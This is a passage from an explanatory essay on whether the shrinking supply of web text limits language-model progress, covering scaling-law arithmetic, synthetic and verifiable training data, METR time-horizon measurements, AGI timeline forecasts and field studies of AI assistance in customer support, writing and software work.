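This looks like strong support for slow progress. But the loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens hardly test ability at all, such as the "of" in "as a matter of fact". Suppose that one token in a hundred depends on some skill, such as carrying a digit in a sum, and that a better model raises the probability of those tokens from 2 to 90 per cent. The loss falls by only

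0.01 × ln(0.90/0.02) ≈ 0.04,

which is about what the corrected formula gives for going from 1.5 to 15 trillion tokens. Yet the model has gone from almost always failing at the skill to nearly always succeeding. The same fall could also come from a slight improvement on every token and no new skill at all, and the loss alone can't tell us which has happened.

Hoffmann and colleagues' own test is a real example of a small fall in loss with a noticeable effect. They trained Chinchilla with the same computing power as an earlier model, Gopher, but made it a quarter of the size and gave it more than four times as much text. By the corrected formula, Chinchilla's loss is only about 0.03 lower than Gopher's, but it scored 67.5 per cent on the MMLU knowledge test, over seven points more than Gopher.

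### How much text is left

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimate in *Will we run out of data?* (2022, revised 2024) that the part of the web indexed by search engines holds about 510 trillion tokens, though the true figure could be anywhere from 130 to 2,100 trillion. They think 10 to 40 per cent of this data is good enough to train on once duplicates are removed, but developers can use good text more than once. Allowing for both, Epoch AI, the institute behind the paper, puts the useful stock at about 300 trillion tokens.

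The largest training sets had around 10 trillion tokens at the time of the revision and were growing about 2.4-fold a year. At that rate, they would reach 300 trillion tokens in a little under four years. Villalobos and colleagues give 2028 as the median date by which developers will be using all the text there is, with a range from 2026 to 2032. The date would come sooner if developers overtrained their models, which means training small models on more text than the scaling law recommends because small models cost less to run.

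New writing is unlikely to delay the date much, since Villalobos and colleagues expect the indexed web to grow by no more than 10 per cent a year. People uploaded perhaps 180 to 500 trillion tokens to the internet in 2024, far more than that growth, but most of this text stays outside the indexed web. A company that runs a large social platform or email service may therefore have training data that its competitors lack, if its users and the law allow it to train on their messages.

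The forecast has already been pushed back once. The 2022 version of the paper predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2026, but Fortune (2024) reports that researchers had since learned to use their data better, including by training on the same sources several times. The exact situation in late 2026 is hard to know because the leading developers keep their training data private. The most informative outside look came from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, which spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR saw no sign that a data shortage would hold Anthropic back over the next twelve months, though it said it had no confidence in that conclusion.

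Whether the stock of text lasts until 2027 or 2032 may also matter less than it seems. If the corrected formula holds at this scale, going from 15 trillion tokens to the full 300 trillion would lower the loss by only about another 0.02, so models have already gained most of the benefit from the quantity of text.

### Getting more from the same text

The easiest remedy is to repeat the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (Muennighoff and colleagues, 2023) studied how well this works. According to Villalobos and colleagues' summary of the results, repeating text and adding computer code could each make up for a cut of up to 75 per cent in the available text. However, the model learns less from each further pass, and even unlimited repetition helped no more than having somewhere between 3 and 15 times as much text. Villalobos and colleagues consider a factor of 5 realistic. With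 training sets growing 2.4-fold a year, that would delay a shortage of text by less than two years, and their forecast already includes this delay.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) examines how a developer should train on a fixed amount of text with unlimited computing power. One method is to train several models on the same text and combine their predictions. Another is self-distillation, in which a new model trains on the output of an earlier one. Self-distillation worked better than the best ordinary training on the same text. This is consistent with the data processing inequality because the new model only makes better use of the same information.

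Training on a model's own output can also do harm. In model collapse, each generation of models trains only on the previous generation's output, and whatever was rare in the original text is gradually lost. Suppose one sentence in a million mentions a rare disease, and a model generates a million sentences to train its successor. Even if the model gives such sentences exactly the right probability, there is a 37 per cent chance that none of the new sentences mentions the disease. In that case, neither the successor nor any later model in the chain can learn that the disease exists.

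The usual reply is that developers can prevent collapse by keeping the real data in the mix. A simpler problem shows why this works. Suppose we measure a thousand people to estimate the average height of a population. We then invent a thousand people whose heights scatter around our estimate, take their average as the new estimate, invent another thousand around that, and so on. If each batch replaces the one before, the errors pile up, and after 100 rounds the expected squared error is 100 times what it was after the first. If we instead keep every batch, including the real one, and average them all, each new batch is a smaller part of the collection and does less damage. The squared error then grows in proportion to

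1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …

which never exceeds 1.65, however many rounds we add.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued for this approach in 2024. *Pre-training under infinite compute* describes their work as the most optimistic on self-generated data, but notes that it did not compare methods using equal computing power or equal amounts of data. Avoiding collapse also does not mean that a model improves. In the height example, adding invented people, however many, never makes the estimate better than the one from the thousand real measurements.

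### Data made to order

Developers can pay people to write what the web lacks. According to Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, AI companies commonly spend thousands to millions of dollars on training data that looks practically identical to the questions in a benchmark. Such data adds a negligible amount to a training corpus. If a million dollars pays for 10,000 hours of expert work and an expert writes a thousand tokens an hour, the money buys 10 million tokens, or one millionth of a 10-trillion-token corpus.

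Expert data can still be worth the money, because in the DataAlchemy experiments a few dozen well-chosen examples were enough to fill a gap. But a model trained this way may do better on the benchmark without doing much better on the work the benchmark is supposed to represent. Interconnects considers the rise in scores far less extraordinary for this reason. This part of the supply is the hardest to assess because no public measurements seem to exist of how much a given amount of expert data improves a model's ability.

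A model can also write practice material for another model. In *RESYN*, He, Weir and colleagues (2026) started with about a hundred keywords for kinds of reasoning and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write eight small programs for each. Every program generates puzzles at five levels of difficulty and includes a verifier. One program fills a grid with random numbers, generates a question about which route between opposite corners has the smallest total, and computes the answer with a standard algorithm. Claude then checked the programs for loopholes and unclear questions. The researchers also discarded programs whose puzzles did not get harder at the higher levels, which left 418.

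They used 16,000 of the puzzles for reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 65.9 to 75.2 per cent, and its score on a harder successor rose from 11.2 to 14.3 per cent. The puzzles included no mathematics exercises as such, but the model also improved at mathematics, from 82.3 to 91.4 per cent on school problems and from 9.8 to 14.0 per cent on AIME 2024.

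Training with the verifiers raised the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard by 14 per cent of its starting value. When the model trained instead on Claude's solutions, with no program to check them, the score rose by only 4 per cent. The same number of puzzles also gave better results when they came from more programs, which fits the earlier finding that varied training data leads small networks to more general methods.

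The gain on BIG-Bench Hard is less impressive than it looks, because Claude had suggested some of the keywords after seeing a problem from each of that benchmark's tasks. The mathematics results don't have this weakness, though a stronger model had designed the exercises. Having a stronger model write the programs relies less on its abilities than having it write the answers, because a program can check a solution that its author could not have found by reasoning in words, much as anyone can check a completed sudoku. Unlike a website, one such program can produce as many exercises as a developer wants, but only exercises that a program can mark.

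### The measured pace

If the shortage of text were already holding models back, general measures of ability should show it. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks on a single scale. Epoch AI found that the best score on the index rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, roughly 90 per cent faster than before. A later calculation puts the rate at 14 points a year since late 2024. Epoch AI (2026) links the acceleration to the arrival of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1.

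The newest figure comes from OpenAI's own version of the index. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), the best models have gained 16.4 points a year on it since August 2025. The two versions may differ in ways that explain the gap between their figures, so this is stronger evidence that progress has not slowed than that it has sped up again.

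METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task, in human time, at which it succeeds half the time. As Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains, METR had human experts do tasks that took from a second to eight hours or more, then gave models the same tasks. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists the results: about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, 40 minutes for o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. METR originally estimated that the horizon doubled every seven months, but later estimates are closer to four.

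METR's test had too few long tasks to measure Opus 4.6 precisely. To locate a model's horizon, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks it completes, and Opus 4.6 completed some of the hardest. METR's estimate therefore ranges from 5 to 66 hours, which implies that the horizon had doubled about every five months since o1 at the low end and about every two months at the high end. METR later gave Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, a horizon of "at least 16 hours" and said that its tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons.

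The two measures agree well. Among the models METR has tested, five points on the Epoch index correspond to about one doubling of the horizon, so a gain of 15 points a year means the horizon doubles about every four months. But their agreement isn't independent confirmation, because both measures rely mostly on tasks whose answers are easy to check.

METR has since tried to correct this. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents results from a new set of tests. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found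 none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### A possible acceleration at Anthropic

METR's examination of Anthropic suggests that progress there has sped up. Since October 2025, the company's models have gained points on Anthropic's own version of the index 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause this, and guesses that about 80 per cent of the acceleration comes from Anthropic's researchers using AI. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that a large new supply of data might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it has lasted.

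If that is right, models are improving through better research as well as more data, which would weaken the argument for small steps. Before the report came out, Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most convincing, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement. The result also depends on models the public can't use. TheZvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that one could argue from public models alone that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old rate. METR warns that its starting period may have been unusually slow and that the index may exaggerate real improvement, because it covers tasks that are easy to check.

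### Slower progress on real research

The writer Ramez Naam argues that models do much worse on real work than on benchmarks. In September 2026, OpenAI published figures on how often its models completed its own researchers' tasks without help. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam used these figures to estimate that the models had an 80 per cent chance of success only on tasks that would take a person about 15 minutes. He also estimated that they had done no better in July than over the first seven months of the year as a whole. Extrapolation from the Epoch index would have suggested that GPT-5.6 Sol could manage tasks of about 4 hours at the same success rate.

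Newer figures have changed this picture somewhat. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), reports that success on tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October. Naam no longer finds that progress is flat. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimates that the task length at which models succeed 80 per cent of the time is about 9 minutes for Google and, after allowing for ambiguous or impossible tasks, about 16 minutes for OpenAI. He now argues that this length is growing far more slowly than the benchmarks suggest.

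Much of this disagreement depends on the choice of 80 per cent. The last two rows of the table are rough calculations from OpenAI's figures, assuming that the odds of success fall by the same factor each time a task doubles in length.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Task length at 50% success (calculated) | 50 minutes | 2.2 hours |
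| Task length at 80% success (calculated) | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The task length at 50 per cent success doubled about every five months, close to METR's trend, but the length at 80 per cent hardly changed. The agents became much better at sometimes finishing a long task, but they still failed at about one short task in five. These calculations extrapolate a long way from two data points, especially at 80 per cent, though the result for October agrees with Naam's estimate. OpenAI also cautions that its researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so some of the improvement may not come from the models.

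The type of task made a large difference. OpenAI's agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that run finished models. Since that code can also be tested, having a verifier doesn't by itself make a task easy for a model.

Another discouraging result comes from a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Volunteers had already cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR gave each of six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a near-record version. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8, made training about 1 and 1.5 per cent faster, respectively, while each 1 per cent had taken the volunteers roughly $2,500 worth of labour. Older models made no real progress. Neither of the best two is among today's strongest models,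 so the result is somewhat out of date.

### What the growth depended on

Progress on well-defined tasks has not slowed as the supply of unused text has shrunk. This is evidence against the conclusion of the argument for small steps. It is not evidence against the premise that abilities grow only when training data grows or improves, because the data did grow. Developers added problems with verifiers, exercises from paid experts, and the models' own successful attempts. The argument's mistake was the assumption that human text is the whole supply of training data.

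Uneven progress suggests that models still depend heavily on what they can practise. Naam points out that in fields such as formal mathematics, machines can generate unlimited training data and check it almost perfectly. Models have advanced very fast there but lag on the tasks METR chose for the judgement they require. Judgement may be harder for reasons other than a lack of training data. A clearer test would be to pick a subject in which models are weak, find a way to generate and mark exercises in it, and see whether models then improve faster there than in similar subjects without such exercises.

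Unlike web text, practice of this kind can't run out, but it uses a lot of computing power. *METR Time Horizons* expects the pace to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of what developers spend on computing. When it accounts for 1 per cent of that budget, doing ten times as much raises total spending by only 9 per cent, but when it accounts for half, doing ten times as much multiplies the total by 5.5. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI has been improving faster but that each further unit of progress has cost more than the one before, according to Noahpinion's summary in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*

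## What forecasters expect for the next few years

Some forecasters expect rising costs to slow AI progress from 2027, while others expect AI to do AI research better than people by then. Their predicted dates for human-level AI range from next year to the middle of the century. These forecasts are informed opinions, so they can't settle whether training data limits AI, but the reasons behind them show which limits forecasters take seriously.

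### How much depends on the definition

In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines will outperform people at every possible task by 2047, provided science continues undisrupted. They gave the same chance that machines will be able to take over every occupation by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The 69-year gap suggests that many answers depended on the wording of the question.

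Some forecasts use definitions that are too easy to meet. Forecasters on the site Metaculus gave a 95 per cent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but the question defined parity by exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. An AI could meet that definition and still be unable to do most jobs. Other forecasts give no definition. Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the *State of AI Report 2026* simply predicts "AGI 2027". AGI (artificial general intelligence) usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. By the report's own grading, two of its ten predictions from last year were right, five were partly right and three were wrong.

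### Forecasts of slower progress

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly questions AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with strong records of predicting world events). Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked when most panellists would agree that AGI exists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, does at least 90 per cent of the useful tasks better than a professional at the 90th percentile. The system must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour it replaces.

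The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that this will happen before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave 2047. Because the 2050 date assumes that it happens before 2100, the date for an overall 50 per cent chance is later. Multiplying the experts' figures gives about a 40 per cent chance by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065, which puts that date in the late 2050s. This estimate is rough because it combines medians from separate questions.

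When panellists are asked when they will agree, they also have to predict one another's views. Critics objected to this kind of question after the panel's first report, and the Forecasting Research Institute revised the report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question includes no assumptions about training data, so each date reflects the panellist's own view of it.

These experts expect large advances before 2050. Their median date for a model that completes eight-hour software tasks with 80 per cent success is 2030. On average, they gave a 70 per cent chance that by 2040 AI will matter at least as much as electricity did.

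Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+". In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread with Toby Ord*, from February 2026, he argues that reinforcement learning helps only with tasks that have verifiable rewards and that AI companies care enough about to train on. He also thinks the costs of long reasoning are rising very rapidly. But he wouldn't be surprised if METR's time horizons kept rising, partly because they are measured with little regard to cost, so longer horizons alone wouldn't show that his forecast was wrong.

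*Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* replies that better algorithms multiply the effect of computing power by about 3 each year, and better hardware by 1.4. Together they multiply it by 4.2 a year, or tenfold every 1.6 years, even if AI's share of the economy stops growing. This argument is strong if algorithms keep improving at that rate. But if researchers find better algorithms by running ever larger experiments, a limit on spending would slow that improvement too.

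Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect AI to take decades to transform the economy. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish inventing new methods from developing products and from spreading those products through workplaces. Their forecast is mostly about product development and adoption, and they say it holds even if methods improve arbitrarily fast. Their main precedent is electricity, which hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines.

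Some of the obstacles Narayanan and Kapoor describe concern data. Much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so a model can't learn it by reading and would need feedback from real work, perhaps separately in each organisation. AlphaZero learned chess within hours by playing itself. Self-driving cars also improved by repeatedly driving and collecting data, but they needed over two decades because mistakes on the road are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that societies will allow a rapid increase in the experiments on people needed to test new drugs and economic policies.

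In May 2026, Google claimed that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916.92. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) object that students often write simple operating systems as an exercise, that plenty of the code is public, and that Google did not report checking whether the agents had copied it. The demonstration therefore shows little about whether agents can write new kinds of software.

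### Forecasts of faster progress

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) forecasts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading company would sooner lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. Kokotajlo moved his median date from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because METR's horizon was growing faster than he had thought. In August, the group moved its dates slightly earlier in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026).

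The next change, in November, was much larger. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) forecast that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows development. The term means AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The update also gives a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

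Their main reason was METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, and its guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. They calculate that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast, which is close to 2^0.8. But METR's range for the total speedup is 1.3 to 3, which gives a range of 1.2 to 2.4 by the same calculation.

In August, even the most aggressive version of the group's model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November. Either the model or the measurement could be wrong, and Lifland and colleagues mostly trust the measurement. In the model runs that match it, the median date for the superhuman researcher is February 2027, while their simpler extrapolations give dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. They call their analysis of what went wrong highly preliminary. The blogger Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*,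 agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent.

People at AI companies also now expect AGI sooner. Demis Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away. He now says 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that Shane Legg, another co-founder of Google DeepMind, raised his probability of AGI by 2028 from 50 to 65 per cent in November. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI aims to have an AI researcher that can advance deep learning by March 2028, though this is a target rather than a forecast.

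These people see unreleased models, but they also have products to sell. Hassabis acknowledges that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments prepare. In April, he said models still lacked continuous learning from experience, reliable memory and consistent reasoning. More web text would not obviously supply any of these.

### What the disagreement is about

The fast forecasts and Ord's slower one differ more on how much a model can improve through practice with a verifier than on how much unused text is left, which has little effect on any of them.

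Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that models' time horizon on easily checked software tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's tests. Its author had expected it to be 4 times as long. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, the horizon is a third to a half as long as on METR's tests. The horizon on easily checked tasks is therefore about 40 to 60 times as long as on everyday work, so the date a forecaster predicts depends heavily on the choice of tasks.

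Redwood sees no sign that the gap between METR's tests and everyday work is growing rapidly, while Naam believes that the gap between forecasts and real work widens every month. Both could be right, because Redwood measures the task length at which models succeed half the time, and Naam measures the length at which they succeed 80 per cent of the time. Naam finds that, by this stricter measure, the length of research task that OpenAI's models can complete grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

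Forecasters also disagree about tasks that can't be checked automatically. A superhuman AI researcher could lead to the automation of all white-collar work only if skills transfer from checkable tasks to the rest, or if it finds a way to train models on tasks that can't be checked automatically. The experiments on reinforcement learning showed transfer only between checkable tasks. In an example from Narayanan and Kapoor, it is easy to test whether a model sorts legal requests by area of law, but reasonable lawyers disagree about what makes a good legal filing. Narayanan and Kapoor think automating filings would change the profession far more than automating sorting.

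A third disagreement is about whether AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's employees guessed in informal polls that its best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR estimates the company's overall speedup at about twofold and, according to Infobae, regards the polls as very weak evidence. Faster individual work doesn't speed up a company's progress by the same amount, because the company also has to wait for training runs and decide which experiments are worth running.

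METR concludes that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own, according to a statement by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepts many of METR's findings but finds it hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up the company's research. METR saw no major bottleneck in data, computing power or algorithms, though its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times while it was at Anthropic.

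Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research automatically means faster progress. They cite an analysis of over a billion citations that found new ideas have more trouble breaking through in fields that publish more papers. AI might therefore help researchers refine current methods without leading to new ones. But a forecast for 2027 may still prove right without a new method if the current ones keep improving.

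### How earlier forecasts turned out

Late in 2024, many people expected progress to slow because text was running out. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and a leading advocate of scaling, told Reuters that "everyone is looking for the next thing". A month later, he told a conference that the field had reached "peak data". *Is AI progress slowing down?* describes the death of model scaling as the new dominant narrative, but calls it premature to declare scaling dead.

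People who expected rapid improvement to end when easily available text ran out were wrong. Transformer's *The unseen acceleration* (2025) reports that the best time horizon METR had measured rose from 41 minutes for the leading model of December 2024 to 2 hours 53 minutes a year later. Sutskever made the narrower claim that "scaling the right thing" mattered more than ever. This has held up well, since reinforcement learning and longer reasoning contributed much of the later progress.

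Many numerical forecasts were also too low. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compares his own and other people's predictions with the results.

| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
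| Task length at 80% success on METR's tests | About 3 hours (most forecasters) | Over 3 hours by May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was too low, but it was well above the average for experts, superforecasters and the public, so most of them missed by even more. He thinks he went wrong by assuming that progress would slow halfway back to its pre-2024 pace, and by not appreciating that going from 2 to 4 per cent on a test is as big a step as going from 10 to 20. His comparison favours optimists in one respect, because benchmark results arrive quickly and mostly concern tasks that a program can check.

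Forecasters' largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median date for AI to solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems was about 2054. A year later, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reported that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve such a problem by 2040. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in September 2026. On 20 November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had produced with Claude. Inc. Russia reports that the Riemann proof had passed all the main independent technical checks by 27 November, although the Clay Institute has not yet recognised either result.

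An older forecast, by Ajeya Cotra and Tom Davidson, failed for a different reason. According to a retrospective quoted in the discussion of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, they predicted spending and the price of computing power well, but they expected algorithms to become 30 per cent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was 200 per cent. Over five years, the expected rate gives about a fourfold gain and the actual rate about a 240-fold gain. A forecast based on the supply of text could go wrong in the same way if the forecaster assumes that models will never learn more from each page than they do now.

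Other forecasts were too fast, or looked that way for a while. *AI 2027* placed its intelligence explosion in 2027, but by the start of 2026 Kokotajlo's median date for the automated coder alone was late 2029. Part of this shift arises because the scenario described the group's most likely course of events, which came earlier than their median. Second Thoughts reports that, in the group's own grading, the speed-up from AI was at one point only 17 per cent of what the scenario had predicted. By November, the group thought AI's effect on the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. The two figures may not measure exactly the same thing, but the reversal suggests that nobody can yet measure this effect well.

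According to TheZvi, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI progress to be only 1.15 to 1.3 times as fast this year. His forecast looks too low compared with METR's central estimate, but it would be right if the low end of METR's range is correct.

Forecasters were much more accurate about the wider economy. Todd and most others expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he finds none. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account, but it also fits many accounts of faster change, few of which included such effects this early. Customers are already paying more for AI than superforecasters expected them to pay by the end of the year, which is harder to reconcile with slow adoption.

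## What language models have changed in language-based work

The value those customers get for their money depends partly on how much of their work resembles what a model has already learned. It also depends on how much time a person needs to find the model's mistakes, and benchmarks rarely measure this time.

### The arithmetic of a support desk

Suppose that a support desk receives 100 written requests a day and that a person takes 10 minutes to answer each one, or 1,000 minutes in all. Eighty of the requests are routine, such as a forgotten password, and a model drafts a correct answer to 95 per cent of them. The other 20 are unusual, and the model gets only half of those right. A person spends 2 minutes checking each draft and writes a new answer from scratch if the draft is wrong. The model gets 4 routine and 10 unusual requests wrong, so the day's work takes

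100 × 2 + 14 × 10 = 340 minutes.

The table shows what happens if the mix of requests or the checking time changes.

| Unusual requests | Minutes to check a draft | Wrong drafts | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 14 | 340 |
| 60 | 2 | 32 | 520 |
| 20 | 8 | 14 | 940 |
| 60 | 8 | 32 | 1,120 |

The same model saves two-thirds of the time in the first row and almost nothing in the third. In the last row, the desk would do better without it. A draft is worth checking only if the check takes less time than the draft saves on average. The model gets unusual requests right half the time, so checking one of those drafts has to take less than 5 minutes.

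If each check takes 8 minutes, the desk should therefore answer unusual requests by hand, which would cut the time in the third row from 940 to 880 minutes. But staff can do this only if they can tell which requests are unusual before they read the drafts.

The example also assumes that checkers catch every mistake. If they spend only one minute on each draft and catch half of the mistakes, the time in the first row falls to 170 minutes, but seven customers get a wrong answer. This would look like an improvement in a study that measures only time.

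### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) is the best-known study of a real support desk. It covers 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who answered small American businesses' questions about a large company's software. The company gave some agents an assistant that suggested replies and linked to technical documents. The agents could use, edit or ignore its suggestions.

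The assistant ran on GPT-3, a 2020 model, further trained on the company's support conversations. Its developers labelled those conversations by outcome and gave more weight to those that top agents handled. Agents got access at different times, mainly because only two people could train them to use it. The researchers could therefore compare each agent's change in performance with changes among colleagues who did not yet have the assistant.

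Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more problems per hour. The least skilled fifth improved by 36 per cent, while the most skilled fifth did not improve significantly and their customers became slightly less satisfied. Agents with the assistant did as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six.

This is consistent with the assistant passing on methods from its training data. New agents get advice based on what the best agents do, while the best agents mostly get advice to do what they already do. The least skilled agents' messages also became more like those of the most skilled, which fits this explanation. As Sutton says, mimicry can be very useful without producing anything new.

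The average chat became only 8.5 per cent shorter, far less than the saving in the first row of the table. Writing replies was a small part of the job. A typical session lasted about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of it working out what was wrong. They also followed only 38 per cent of the suggestions.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues sorted chats by topic and found that the assistant shortened chats on rarer topics at least as much as chats on the most common ones. It cut the length of chats by about 10 per cent on payroll and account access, which made up half of all chats, by 14 per cent on moderately rare topics, and by 11 per cent on the rarest. Under a simple version of the data limit, the assistant should have helped most with common problems, because it had seen the most examples of them.

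This is because the assistant's usefulness depends on how much it knows compared with the person using it. Even a new agent can reset a password, so good advice on passwords saves little time. An agent may never have seen a question about deducting child support from wages, but the company as a whole has probably answered it many times. With a topic's overall frequency held constant, the assistant saved agents 15 per cent of their time on the topics they had handled least and 10 per cent on those they had handled most.

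So a model can help most with tasks that are unusual for the user but common in its training data. This supports the practical reply to the sceptics, since most people's unfamiliar problems are familiar to somebody. The result is much weaker evidence about problems that are new to everyone. Even the rarest topics were ones the company's customers had asked about, and the assistant made no suggestions when it had too little training data on a topic. The researchers measured only how long these chats lasted, so they can't say whether the answers to rare questions were right.

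The assistant may also degrade its own training data. Top agents followed its suggestions more often over time, even though the suggestions slightly lowered the quality of their work. If these agents stop coming up with better answers, later versions of the assistant will have fewer good examples to learn from. Brynjolfsson and colleagues saw no decline in the assistant during the study, but the rollout mostly took place over one autumn and winter, which may be too short a period to show one.

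*Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports a newer field experiment at the Chinese company Alibaba, which found less benefit. AI assistance improved agents' interactions with customers but didn't resolve more of the underlying problems, and it disrupted the work of the best agents. Models can easily learn to write fluent, polite replies from general text, but solving a customer's problem may require their order history or the authority to give a refund.

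### Writing and translation

Early experiments on other kinds of writing had similar results. According to Brynjolfsson and colleagues' review, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang (2023) found that people with ChatGPT completed professional writing tasks faster, and other researchers found benefits for law students taking an exam and for management consultants. In each case, less skilled people accounted for most of the improvement. But the consultants sometimes did worse with GPT-4 when a task was beyond its abilities, so the person in charge did not always catch the model's mistakes.

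These experiments set self-contained tasks, which suits a model that has no information about the user's workplace. The instructions for writing a press release, for example, include all the relevant facts, whereas an employee writing one at work may first have to find out which facts the finance director will allow.

Translation depends more obviously on training data, because some languages have far more written text than others. A model can learn French legal phrasing from a huge number of documents, but many smaller languages have few legal documents online. Drafts are also harder to check when few people at a firm can read the language, because only someone who knows both languages can tell that a translation is weak and correct it. In the terms of the support desk example, working in a smaller language may increase both the number of wrong drafts and the time needed to check them.

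In the support study, agents' messages became easier to understand and more like a native speaker's when they used the assistant, and agents in the Philippines improved more than those in the United States. The target was American business English, perhaps the variety of any language best covered by training data, so the result may not carry over to a firm that writes to customers in Quechua.

### Software: more code and more to check

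Software is the best-measured kind of language-based work because programmers' tools record nearly everything they do. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to double their productivity with AI within a year. The officer chose to measure productivity by pull requests, which are sets of changes that programmers submit for review before adding them to the main code. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026.

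The average rose from 21.2 to 44.3 pull requests per developer per month, so the company met its target. But some of the rise may have had other causes. After allowing for everything that affected all developers in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI increased output by 46 per cent. Two other statistical methods put the average effect of starting to use AI at only 14 and 18 per cent, and neither figure was clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with use.

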